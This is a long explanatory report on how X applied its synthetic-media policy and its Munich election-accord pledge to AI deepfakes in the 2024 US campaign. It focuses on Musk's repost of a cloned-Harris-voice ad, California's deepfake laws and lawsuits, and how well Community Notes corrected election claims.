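# How X enforced its manipulated-media rules on AI deepfakes in the 2024 US election

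## What did X's rule forbid, and what did X promise in Munich?

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. X, the social network Elon Musk bought as Twitter in October 2022, had two public commitments on deepfakes during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The first was its own "Synthetic and manipulated media policy" (the manipulated-media rule), in a version dated April 2023. The second was the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, a voluntary pledge that X and 19 other technology companies announced in Munich on 16 February 2024. Both leave X considerable discretion, so any verdict on its conduct depends on their exact wording.

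### Cheap voices and a smaller staff

By early 2024, a convincing fake of a politician's voice cost almost nothing to make. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received calls in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for the calls. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, an acquaintance produced the recording for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and a contractor placed 9,581 calls. In an NBC News report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the acquaintance said the recording took less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1.

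The law on telephone calls like those was fairly clear. In February the regulator confirmed that its limits on robocalls cover AI voices. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) pointed out in the Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the ruling did not cover audio deepfakes on social media. Congress had also passed no law on AI in politics, so much depended on the platforms' own rules. Political deepfakes were a small part of what those rules had to cover. Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) found in *The spread of synthetic media on X* that most of the synthetic media they identified on the platform was neither political nor malicious, though deepfakes of political figures persisted.

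X had fewer people for this work than Twitter had. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained staffing figures from the company by legal notice. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (eSafety, 2024) reports that the worldwide number of trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell from 4,062 just before Musk's purchase to 2,849 at the end of May 2023, and the number of engineers working on safety fell from 279 to 55.

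X also cut its elections team. In August 2023 it announced that it was expanding its safety and elections teams. Less than a month later, The Hill's *Elon Musk makes cuts to X's election integrity team* (2023) reports, Musk confirmed cuts to the election integrity team, saying "Yeah, they're gone". The size of the cut comes from the technology news site The Information, not from X. AFP's *Musk guts X's election integrity teams ahead of major votes* (2023) puts it at half of the global team, and The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Axes Half of X's Election Integrity Team* adds that reportedly no more than six people remained, down from around two dozen before Musk took over.

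### The manipulated-media rule

Twitter announced the first version of the rule in February 2020. Roth and Achuthan, the managers who introduced it on the company's blog, reported more than 6,500 responses to their consultation. Respondents preferred labels (notices that the company itself puts on a post) to deletion. Nearly nine in ten accepted warning labels on significantly altered content, while 55 percent of Americans surveyed accepted removing all of it. The rule followed that preference. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) described it as covering a wide range of material with narrow criteria for deletion.

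The 2023 text has the same general design. In X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the company banned "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media" where such material could mislead users and do harm. It then set three tests for labeling or removing a post:

- an alteration test: someone has significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated or fabricated the media;
- a context test: someone has shared the media deceptively or with false context;
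- a harm test: the media are likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm.

X's rule joined the alteration and context tests with "or" and the context and harm tests with "and", without making clear how to group them. A cloned voice that met only the alteration test would therefore break the rule on one reading, but on the other it would also have to meet the harm test.

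| How the tests might combine | When a cloned-voice clip breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| (Alteration or context) and harm | The clip is deceptively altered and likely to confuse or harm, whatever the caption |
| Alteration, or (context and harm) | The clip is deceptively altered, even if harm is unlikely |
| All three together | The clip is deceptively altered, the user shared it deceptively, and harm is likely |

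Each combination has some support. The top row fits the opening ban best, since that sentence joins altered and out-of-context media as alternatives and adds harm as a further condition. The middle row resembles Twitter's practice under the 2020 text, when Twitter usually labeled deceptively altered media on that ground alone and banned outright only media that met every test. The strictest combination matches the one-sentence summary in the general X Rules, where X forbade users to "deceptively share" manipulated media likely to cause harm. However, X wrote under the alteration heading that it must believe media is significantly altered before it labels or removes it. That would exclude genuine footage with a false caption, which the rule expressly covers. The top row seems the most natural reading, but X could defend a narrower one from its own words.

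A cloned voice easily meets most of the alteration test. The factors X listed include "overdubbed audio" that fundamentally changes the meaning of a clip, and the fabrication or simulation of a real person, "especially through use of artificial intelligence algorithms", a reference to AI that was absent from Twitter's 2020 text. But the alteration must be deceptive as well as significant, and X reserved the right not to act when it cannot reliably determine that media are fake. X wrote that it may use its own technology or reports from outside partners to determine this, so the reach of the rule depends partly on how much effort the company puts into looking.

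The context test depends on what the user writes around the clip. In 2020 Twitter considered whether that context made the fabrication clear. By 2023 X was considering whether it gave "true and factual information", and looking for signs of deception such as presenting fiction as fact or misquoting someone. A fake posted with a vague remark that neither vouches for it nor discloses what it is fits neither version neatly.

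The penalty depended largely on the likely harm. X reserved deletion for media likely to cause serious harm, such as threats to physical safety, widespread civil unrest, and voter suppression or intimidation. It said it may label media likely to cause only widespread confusion about a public issue. Its list of such issues includes health, immigration and "social and political stability" but does not name elections. X would therefore more probably label a fake that makes a candidate look foolish than order its deletion.

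X generally allowed memes and satire, provided they "do not cause significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". A post meant as a joke could therefore lose its protection if many viewers took it for a real recording. X did not define "significant" or explain how it would measure confusion. It gave similar protection to commentary, cartoons and posts that corrected a falsehood.

The penalties for a post short of deletion were a label, a warning before users share or like it, reduced visibility, a block on likes, replies and reposts, or a link to an explanation. X expected to combine several of them in most cases. For an account that advances or keeps sharing harmful misleading narratives, it could go on to a lock or suspension. Nearly all of this is phrased as what X "may" do. On the other hand, X wrote in no exemption for politicians, popular accounts or the company's owner.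 (It later folded the rule into a broader authenticity policy, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*.)

X's separate *Civic integrity policy* (2023) prohibited misleading people about when, where or how to vote, and posting false information meant to keep them from voting. It generally permitted inaccurate statements about candidates. A cloned voice announcing the wrong polling day would therefore break this policy, while one attributing invented opinions to a candidate would mainly fall under the manipulated-media rule.

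### The Munich accord

The pledge, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers "Deceptive AI Election Content". It defines this as convincing audio, video or images, made with AI, that either deceptively misrepresent how a candidate, election official or other key figure in an election looks, sounds or behaves, or misinform voters about when, where or how they can lawfully vote. The definition excludes text and "cheapfakes", which are made with ordinary editing, although the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can do the same damage. X's own rule is wider in that it covers any technique. But the accord's definition has no separate harm test, so a convincing and deceptive fake of a candidate qualifies whether or not it is likely to cause harm.

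The companies made eight commitments, to run through 2024. In plain words, they would:

1. develop and use technology that reduces the risk, such as watermarks or signed metadata that identify AI-made images and recordings;
2. assess their AI models to understand how people might abuse them for this purpose;
3. seek to detect such content on their platforms;
4. seek to "appropriately address" what they detect, consistently with free expression and safety;
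5. share good practice with one another, and explore ways of sharing tools and technical signals;
6. tell the public how they deal with such content;
7. keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts;
8. support public awareness and media literacy.

The accord's commitments apply to a company only "where they are relevant" to its services, according to the press release for the signing, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Microsoft, a signatory arguing for the accord in *Meeting the moment* (2024), describes the first two commitments as chiefly about the tools that create deepfakes, and the third and fourth as about detection and response. Those two are the core of what X promised as a distributor, and the last four apply to any signatory. Musk's separate AI company, xAI, is not even on the longer list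 of 27 signatories in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*.

In Munich, X promised only to try to detect deepfakes, and the suggested methods (detection software, moderation services, a way for the public to report fakes) are all optional. The examples under the fourth commitment are publishing policies and working to give users context about AI-made material. X had published a policy ten months before it signed, so on a lenient reading it had already done part of what the fourth and sixth commitments call for.

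The signatories wrote that platforms "will pay attention to context", in particular to safeguard educational, documentary, artistic, satirical and political expression. They did not include X's condition that satire must not cause confusion. But the accord's definition partly serves the same purpose, because it covers only convincing and deceptive content, which excludes obvious parody.

In the Munich accord, the companies did not promise to remove anything. They set a general goal of "swift and proportionate responses", but no deadline for acting on a particular fake and no provision for an audit. Microsoft, which also signed, went further on its own, promising to remove and ban such content from LinkedIn and other services, with an appeals process and an annual transparency report.

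### First reactions

O'Brien and Swenson reported that X's signature was one of the day's surprises, because an earlier announcement of the pending accord had not mentioned the company and Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, said X would work with its peers against AI threats "while also protecting free speech and maximizing transparency".

Most critics welcomed the accord but doubted that the companies would follow through. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told the Associated Press that the language was weaker than one might have expected. Bond (2024) observed in NPR's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* that the accord largely described work already under way and did not spell out any enforcement. In *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, Public Citizen called for legislation in addition to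 self-policing. The advocacy group Free Press was harsher. In *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), it counted a total of 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had dropped in the year to November 2023, and argued that new detection technology was no substitute for human reviewers.

The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, made the most specific complaint. It objected that the companies had no duty to report progress and that outsiders had no benchmarks to measure it by. It asked each signatory for monthly reports on, for example, how much AI-generated content it had removed and how many moderators it employed. The Brennan Center also described the companies as committed to removing deceptive content when needed, but the accord's text does not include that commitment.

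Defenders of the accord did not really dispute that its terms were weak. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the Associated Press that each company rightly had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant as "a straitjacket". The Brussels think tank Bruegel called the objections "valid, but also beside the point", since nobody had a complete solution and there was no time to impose one before the year's elections. Bruegel's *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) also argued that companies that had not invested in staff and research would struggle to build much new technology in 2024, but could at least exchange good practice, engage with outsiders and be open about what they were doing. This is a fair standard for X, which had cut its staff, and it makes neglecting transparency harder to excuse than neglecting any other commitment.

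### What X preferred to do

X addressed disputed posts through Community Notes, in which volunteer users write short notes that add context to posts and rate one another's drafts. X shows a note to everyone once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. In its August 2023 announcement about elections, X wrote that it "shouldn't determine the truthfulness of disputed information" and should leave users to debate it. That position is in tension with the manipulated-media rule, which requires X to decide whether a recording is fake.

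A note on a deepfake also differs from a label and does not enforce X's rule. X says in its help pages that notes do not represent its viewpoint, that its staff cannot edit them, and that whether a post breaks the rules is a separate matter. A note could still count toward the accord, which includes giving users context among its suggested ways to address deceptive content.

Judging a particular post under X's rule, such as the ad with a cloned Kamala Harris voice that Musk shared in July 2024, means asking whether the alteration was deceptive, whether viewers were confused enough to defeat a claim of satire, and whether X applied a label or any other penalty. The Munich accord covers X's broader practice, including what X did to find deceptive AI election content, how it dealt with what it found, and how much of this it told the public. A failure to delete a deepfake would not by itself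 break the accord.

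## Did Musk's repost of the cloned Harris voice break X's rule?

Kamala Harris's campaign released an ad titled "We Choose Freedom" on 25 July 2024. By the next morning Chris Kohls, a conservative YouTuber who posts as "Mr Reagan", had turned it into a deepfake, replacing her narration with an AI clone of her voice. The voice calls Biden senile, calls Harris the "ultimate diversity hire" and says she does not know the first thing about running the country. The fake also removes the original's images of Donald Trump and JD Vance and adds some of Biden, according to *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Kohls kept the "Harris for President" branding and some genuine clips of her, according to *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, an Associated Press story on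 ABC News.

Kohls posted the video on X at 9:23 a.m. on Friday 26 July with the text "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". Musk posted the same clip at 7:11 p.m., nearly ten hours later. Public Citizen's *Letter to Elon Musk and X* gives these times, but the New York Times put the gap at eight hours. Musk captioned the clip "This is amazing", followed by a laughing emoji, and did not mention parody or AI.

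Musk's post spread much further than Kohls's. It had 98 million views when the New York Times reported on it that weekend and more than 120 million by Sunday afternoon, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk shares manipulated video of Kamala Harris*. Public Citizen counted more than 129 million by about noon Eastern time on Monday 29 July. Quartz reported 14.4 million for Kohls's post at around that time. So about nine in ten of the views that the two posts had collected by then went to the one without the word "parody". (These are X's own counts, and a view does not mean that someone watched the clip to the end.)

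Community Notes contributors began proposing notes on Friday night. The Independent quoted one in which the contributor identified the clip as AI-generated and warned that some people cannot tell such videos from reality. X had displayed no note by Sunday afternoon, and Quartz saw no label on the post on Monday morning. It is unclear whether a note or label appeared later.

By late Sunday Musk had pinned Kohls's original post to his own profile. Visitors to the profile could now learn what the clip was, but people who saw Musk's first post in their feeds still couldn't learn this from the post itself. Musk also replied to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had written that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to ban it. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Shared Misleading AI Video of Vice President Kamala Harris* reproduces Musk's reply,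 which said that a professor with a joke name had told him "parody is legal in America".

### Applying the rule to the two posts

Nobody disputes that the clip is fake. Two experts in AI-generated media confirmed to the Associated Press that much of the audio was synthetic, and Kohls said in a YouTube video that he had used AI. X therefore could not plausibly rely on the provision that let it not act when it could not reliably tell whether media were fake. The clip also uses AI to simulate a real person, which X gives as an example of a significant alteration.

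The remaining question in the alteration test is whether the ad was altered "deceptively." Public Citizen told X that the fabrication was deceptive because the cloned voice was indistinguishable, or nearly so, from Harris's own. Kohls argued in his YouTube video that the ad was obviously a parody, with or without a label.

The two posts differ on the context test because Kohls disclosed the parody in his caption and Musk did not. Public Citizen argued that the video failed the test anyway because it sets invented words over real campaign footage, but that is an objection to how Kohls made the clip, not how he shared it. The group's better point was that Kohls put the word "parody" in the text of his post and not in the video, so the disclosure was lost when Musk posted the clip with his own caption.

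Musk's caption is harder to classify. He did not claim that the ad was real or say anything false about Harris, but he left out the only clear sign that it was a parody, and "This is amazing" could refer to a genuine blunder as easily as a joke. Even the newsletter Platformer, which found the parody "fairly self-evident" in *Welcome to the shitpost election*, pointed out that Musk had removed the label.

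Unlike YouTube, X did not impose a general duty to disclose AI. A disclaimer mattered mainly because it made confusion less likely. Some commentators, however, treated the missing disclaimer as the whole violation. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation*, wrote that Musk "ostensibly violated" the policy by not disclosing the AI audio or marking the video as parody. Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct* similarly treated a clear disclaimer as enough to make such a post acceptable.

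Whether Musk's post broke the rule depends largely on what viewers believed, however the rule is read. On the most natural reading, the post was a violation only if it was likely to cause widespread confusion. The strictest reading would also require X to show that he shared the clip deceptively, which is difficult because his caption was ambiguous. Even if a deceptive alteration were enough by itself to break the rule, the protection for satire would still depend on confusion.

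### Were viewers confused?

The experts who spoke to the Associated Press disagreed about whether the video would fool most people. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the cloned voice very good but thought most people would not believe it was Harris. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, who wrote its letter to X, was certain that most viewers would not assume it was a joke, because the script repeated things Harris's opponents were already saying about her. Both were giving their impressions and cited no survey or experiment.

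Weissman also argued in the letter that the more exaggerated lines come later in the video, when fewer people are still watching than in the first 15 seconds. This is a reasonable point about how people use social media, but it has limits. Even when the fake Harris introduces herself, she says that she is the candidate because Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate", which no campaign would put in its own ad.

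But people do believe implausible jokes. Platformer compared the video with a false story then circulating widely about a passage in JD Vance's memoir. The story had started as a joke on X, and a writer Platformer quoted remarked on how many people had accepted it without question. Platformer thought the people who shared such material knew it was false but would not mind if others believed it.

Nobody appears to have measured how many viewers took the Harris video for a real ad. In a later lawsuit over California's deepfake laws, lawyers for Kohls and others argued in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) that the state had offered no evidence that the content it wanted to ban had deceived any voter anywhere. This is one side's account of the evidence, but California had good reason to produce an example if it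 had one. The proposed notes do not show that viewers were deceived either. The contributor whom The Independent quoted had recognized the fake and was worried that other people would be confused.

The lack of evidence does not show that Musk's repost complied with the rule, because X's harm test requires only that harm be likely. Audience size also matters. If even one view in a hundred left someone believing Harris had said these things, that would be 1.3 million views. X did not explain whether a large number of misled viewers would be enough, or whether they would have to be a large share of the audience.

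X's lawyers wrote in the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that "some would reasonably consider the video to be satire or parody", and cited its most absurd lines. That is a weaker claim than saying nobody could mistake the video for a real ad, and it is not a finding under the manipulated-media rule.

Kohls's post, with its caption, probably fell within X's protection for satire. Musk's repost is a much closer case. The absurd script counts in his favor, but the quality of the voice, the missing label and the very large audience count against him. X could reasonably have found a violation or defended a decision not to find one.

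### What X could have done

In a letter, Public Citizen asked X to take down every copy of the video as a "high-severity" violation. X's rule gave weak support for this, since X reserved deletion for serious harm and the clip did not tell anyone how or when to vote. As a fallback, the letter asked X to label the video, reduce its visibility, and disable likes and reposts, which fits the rule much better.

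Press reports overstated X's obligations in another way. The New York Times and PetaPixel wrote that X's policy required it to label or remove misleading media, but X had mostly written that it "may" do so. X therefore had some freedom to leave even a clear violation alone, though if it never acted against its owner's posts, it could hardly claim to apply the rule to everyone.

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, asked for less than Public Citizen did. According to Quartz, she warned that if Musk and X did not label the post as AI-generated, they would be "unleashing an entire election season" of altered content, whichever party it favored. A label would have taken X little effort and barely affected Musk, since it would only have told his audience what Kohls had already told his own. Kohls's copy of the video was still on YouTube in March 2026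 with the notice "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. YouTube requires users to disclose such material, so the notice may have come from Kohls rather than a moderator. Still, it shows that a platform can leave a political parody up and mark it as synthetic.

In his other well-known AI post about Harris, in early September 2024, Musk shared an AI-generated picture of her in a red uniform with a hammer and sickle and wrote that she had vowed to be a communist dictator on day one. Taken literally, this caption presents fiction as fact, which X listed as a sign of deceptive sharing, while the July video's caption was only vague. But the picture was implausible, unlike the video's convincing voice, and few viewers would have taken it for a real photograph, so the satire protection applies more clearly to this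 post than to the video. It is unclear whether X labeled the post.

### California's laws and the lawsuits

On 31 July, five days after Musk's post, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass a ban on AI deepfakes of federal candidates by unanimous consent. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), she argues that the country cannot rely on state laws and voluntary commitments alone. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, blocked the bill as too broad and vague. The bill exempted parody and satire, so it might not have covered the Harris video anyway.

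California moved faster. On 17 September Newsom signed two laws, AB 2655 and AB 2839, and announced that he had just made the video illegal in the state. AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. It required them to:

- give Californians a way to report deceptive election media, which X's users did not have for the manipulated-media rule;
- reply to each report within 36 hours;
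- remove covered deepfakes of candidates within 72 hours of a report if someone posted them in the 120 days before an election, and label them if someone posted them earlier.

Candidates and officials could go to court to enforce these duties. AB 2839 targeted people who share such media and let anyone who received a covered deepfake sue for damages. Both laws had exceptions for satire and parody, but AB 2839 protected a parody only if it included a disclaimer in a format the state prescribed.

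Kohls sued over both laws the same day, according to the docket in Pollard's case summary, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). On 2 October Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked nearly all of AB 2839, so the law had little chance to affect the campaign. X sued over AB 2655 on 14 November, nine days after the election, and the state agreed not to enforce that law during the case.

Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Mendez did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the right to free speech.

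The judge did decide that question for AB 2839. In the district court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the state had not chosen the least restrictive way to do it. He also objected that the law punished fakes that harm a candidate but not those that flatter one, and found its terms unconstitutionally vague. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his view that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity" but that censorship was not the answer. California appealed the AB 2655 ruling in September 2025, and the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026.

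Neither judgment depended on whether the Harris video had deceived anyone. The lawsuit came closest to that question at a hearing on AB 2839. According to X's brief, the state's lawyers would not say whether the video counted as "materially deceptive content", only that one could argue it either way. Under the definition, the question was whether media would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, which is close to the question under X's rule. If lawyers for the state whose governor wanted to outlaw the video would not say whether it met the definition, it is hard to call X's inaction plainly wrong.

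### What X's objection to AB 2655 means for its pledge

X argued that Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage platforms to regulate themselves, and that California was replacing their judgment with its own. It also said compliance would be a practical burden, because users publish roughly 170 billion posts a year on X and its reviewers would have to decide within three days of a report what would look authentic to a reasonable person and what was parody. Platforms could be sued for removing too little but never for removing too much, so they would have an incentive to take down lawful satire. The free-speech groups FIRE and TechFreedom supported this position in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), arguing that California had turned to removal first when it should have been a last resort.

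None of this contradicts the Munich accord, in which X did not promise to support legislation or remove anything. A company can sincerely intend to find deepfakes and tell users about them while objecting to a state's deadlines and lawsuits. Klobuchar told the Senate that three other signatories, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, had endorsed her bill, but the accord left signatories free to disagree about legislation.

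X's argument about difficulty is less convincing as a defense of its conduct in July 2024. Its rule already called for similar judgments about deception and satire, and X could make them without a deadline or the threat of a lawsuit. Many of the hard cases in its brief involve obscure local candidates or unexplained edits. The Harris video showed one of the most famous politicians in the country, its maker had publicly said he used AI, and newspapers had covered it all weekend.

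X also relied on its own safeguards in court. Its lawyer filed the company's authenticity and civic integrity policies, along with material on Community Notes, as exhibits against AB 2655. The exhibits show that X had alternatives to a state mandate, but not how well they worked. Section 230 generally protects a platform whether it moderates well or badly, so X could win the case without showing that it had kept its pledge.

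## Did Community Notes correct AI election fakes?

Community Notes corrected some AI fakes in 2024, but it was unreliable on contested political posts, including the Harris video. Contributors often proposed accurate notes that X never displayed, because too few people with opposing views rated them helpful. When X did display a note, it usually appeared hours after the post.

### How X decides which notes to display

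In 2024, X users could join Community Notes if they had a valid phone number, an account more than six months old and no rule violations since the start of 2023. These conditions come from *Rated Not Helpful*, an October 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that often criticizes X. New contributors could rate notes but couldn't write them until they had earned a score of five by giving ratings that matched the notes' eventual status. Only contributors can see a proposed note, which they rate as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's software considers the note for display once it has five ratings.

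A majority of helpful ratings is not enough. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the scoring model that they built at Twitter, where Birdwatch was the program's original name. The model predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The middle option counts as 0.5, according to the online explainer *Community Notes by X*. The baseline reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how generous a particular person is. The product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term measures how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for their viewpoints. The model infers each viewpoint, as a single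 number, from patterns in past ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right.

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the baseline, rater and note terms as on viewpoints, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if its note term was at least 0.40 and marked it as not helpful if the term was -0.08 or below. A note in between was labeled "needs more ratings" and stayed hidden.

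Here is an invented example. A deepfake shows a Democratic candidate confessing to fraud, and a contributor proposes a note explaining that the clip is AI-generated. Ten left-leaning contributors (viewpoint +1) and ten right-leaning ones (viewpoint -1) rate the note. The baseline is 0.4, all the rater terms are zero, and the example ignores the penalties. All ten left-leaning raters find the note helpful, so the result depends on the other ten:

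| Right-leaning raters who find the note helpful | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Hidden |
| 4 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| 6 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Displayed |

In the top row, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 - 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches the ratings exactly. Another hundred left-leaning raters who liked the note would therefore not raise its note term. The note would then have 110 helpful ratings out of 120, enough to pass Twitter's earlier 84 percent test, but it would stay hidden under the new test even though it is true.

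Wojcik and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the site than about displaying every good one. In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw a note selected this way were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. By September 2024, X had added several scoring models and extra checks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, so the 2022 formula explains the principle but not exactly how X scored a given note during the campaign.

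### Media notes

A fake often spreads as copies in many separate posts, and an ordinary note appears on only one of them. X therefore lets experienced contributors write media notes, which are attached to an image or video instead of a single post. If a media note passes the rating test, X shows it on every post where its software recognizes the same media. Media notes suit deepfakes well because they stay with a clip even when someone reposts it without the original caption, as Musk did.

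In a letter to Senator Mark Warner on 7 June, Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, said that contributors had written about 3,500 media notes. X was showing these notes on more than 331,000 posts, and people had seen them over 1.1 billion times. Each note appeared on about 95 posts on average, though some matched thousands. Fernández did not say how many of the notes concerned AI or the US election. His examples include deepfake audio of politicians, photoshopped images, old war footage with false captions and clips from video games.

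The letter is inconsistent about video. In one passage Fernández wrote that the feature supported only posts with a single image and that X was working on extending it to video, but elsewhere he described matches to reused "images and video". Research on the notes suggests that the first passage was out of date. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) begins its monthly counts in May 2023 for images and September 2023 for videos, to follow X's introduction of media notes. If those dates are right, X could match videos nine months before the letter, and could have put one note on every copy of the Harris video that its software recognized, provided that contributors on both sides had first rated the note helpful.

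### The missing notes on election posts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined how often this happened for election claims. From more than a million notes, it selected those written between 1 January and 25 August 2024 that contained words such as "ballot" or "voter". It then kept the 3,192 posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total. Of these, 470 were in English and made checkable claims about US elections or candidates. The Center matched 283 of them to independent fact-checks that rated the claims false or misleading.

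On 209 of the 283 misleading posts, contributors had proposed at least one note that the researchers judged accurate, but X was not displaying it. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. Only 20 of the 283 displayed any note. The Center's main result, 74 percent, is the share of misleading posts with an accurate note that X didn't display. The Center mistakenly presented it as the share of accurate notes that went unseen, though some of the 283 posts apparently had no accurate note to display.

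The report's other well-known figure is that the 20 posts with displayed notes had about 13 times as many views as the notes, mainly because the notes came late. For example, a post by the activist Laura Loomer claiming that Biden was having a medical emergency on Air Force One had 23.3 million views. The note on it appeared nearly 16 hours later and had 661,100 views. The Center's introduction wrongly describes the 13-fold gap as one between posts without notes and posts with them, and the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) repeats the mistake.

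The study covered election misinformation in general, not deepfakes specifically. The two largest groups of posts claimed that the 2020 election was stolen (79 posts) and that Democrats were importing illegal voters (73 posts). The researchers' search probably missed some deepfakes, because a note that only identifies a clip as AI-generated might not contain any of the search words.

The sample also doesn't represent all election posts. Requiring at least 150 ratings favors popular and disputed posts, on which agreement is hardest to reach. But displaying a note attracts more ratings (about 39 percent more, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026)), which biases the sample in the other direction by making posts with displayed notes more likely to qualify. The 74 percent is best taken as a finding about prominent, contested claims.

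In *X's crowd-sourced 'Community Notes' fact checks fail to address flood*, Ortutay (2024) quoted Keith Coleman, the X vice president in charge of Community Notes, who defended the program's caution by saying it "maintains a high bar" to keep people's trust across perspectives. Coleman said thousands of notes on elections and politics had met that standard in 2024, and that in the previous month alone people had seen hundreds of such notes tens of millions of times. These figures are compatible with the Center's findings, because X can display thousands of notes and still leave most widely seen false claims without one. Tens of millions of views in a month is also modest for X, where Musk's post of the Harris video alone drew more in a weekend.

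A low display rate is normal for Community Notes. Earlier research cited by Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 11.5 percent of proposed notes were displayed. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of health misinformation, reports that 87.9 percent of notes never left "needs more ratings" status. Some hidden notes are wrong, badly written or duplicates, so these rates alone do not show that the system is failing. The Center's study is more informative because its researchers checked whether the hidden notes were accurate.

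### Late and disappearing notes

Posts that eventually get a helpful note wait a median of 15.3 hours for it, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The average is 65.7 hours because some posts wait for days. At the median pace, a note on Musk's post of the Harris video would have appeared on Saturday morning. Notes can appear faster in a crisis. Fernández reported a median of five hours in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war, excluding media notes, which appear immediately on new copies of media that already have a note.

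Notes reduce sharing once they are displayed. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that they cut subsequent reposts by about 55 percent on right-leaning posts and 42 percent on left-leaning ones, and that earlier notes have a larger effect. Yet Chrysidis and colleagues also cite an analysis that found no significant fall in engagement after Twitter launched the program platform-wide, probably because notes came too late. These results can both be true, because a note can halve later sharing but make little difference to a post's total reach if most of the sharing has already happened.

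X can also withdraw a note as new ratings come in, usually until the note's status becomes final after two weeks. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center at Columbia University, describes an attempt to exploit this. In March 2025, the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate a note displayed on one of the owner's X posts as unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful status. The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and another. The case did not involve AI, and the timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but a campaign could target a note on a deepfake in the same way.

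X has tried to speed up Community Notes since the election. In November 2025, it announced a new scoring pilot. A public comment by outside analysts to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, linked the pilot to criticism of slow notes. A shortage of raters may be making the problem harder. Contributors submitted 59 percent more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026).

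### How common were AI fakes?

AI-generated images were common in election posts on X. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined about 2.5 million images from US election posts made between July and September 2024 and classified roughly 12 percent as AI-generated, compared with 1.4 percent of the texts. A tenth of the users who shared AI images shared 80 percent of those images. Among the 128 most influential of these accounts, 64 were right-leaning, 24 left-leaning, and the rest had no clear affiliation.

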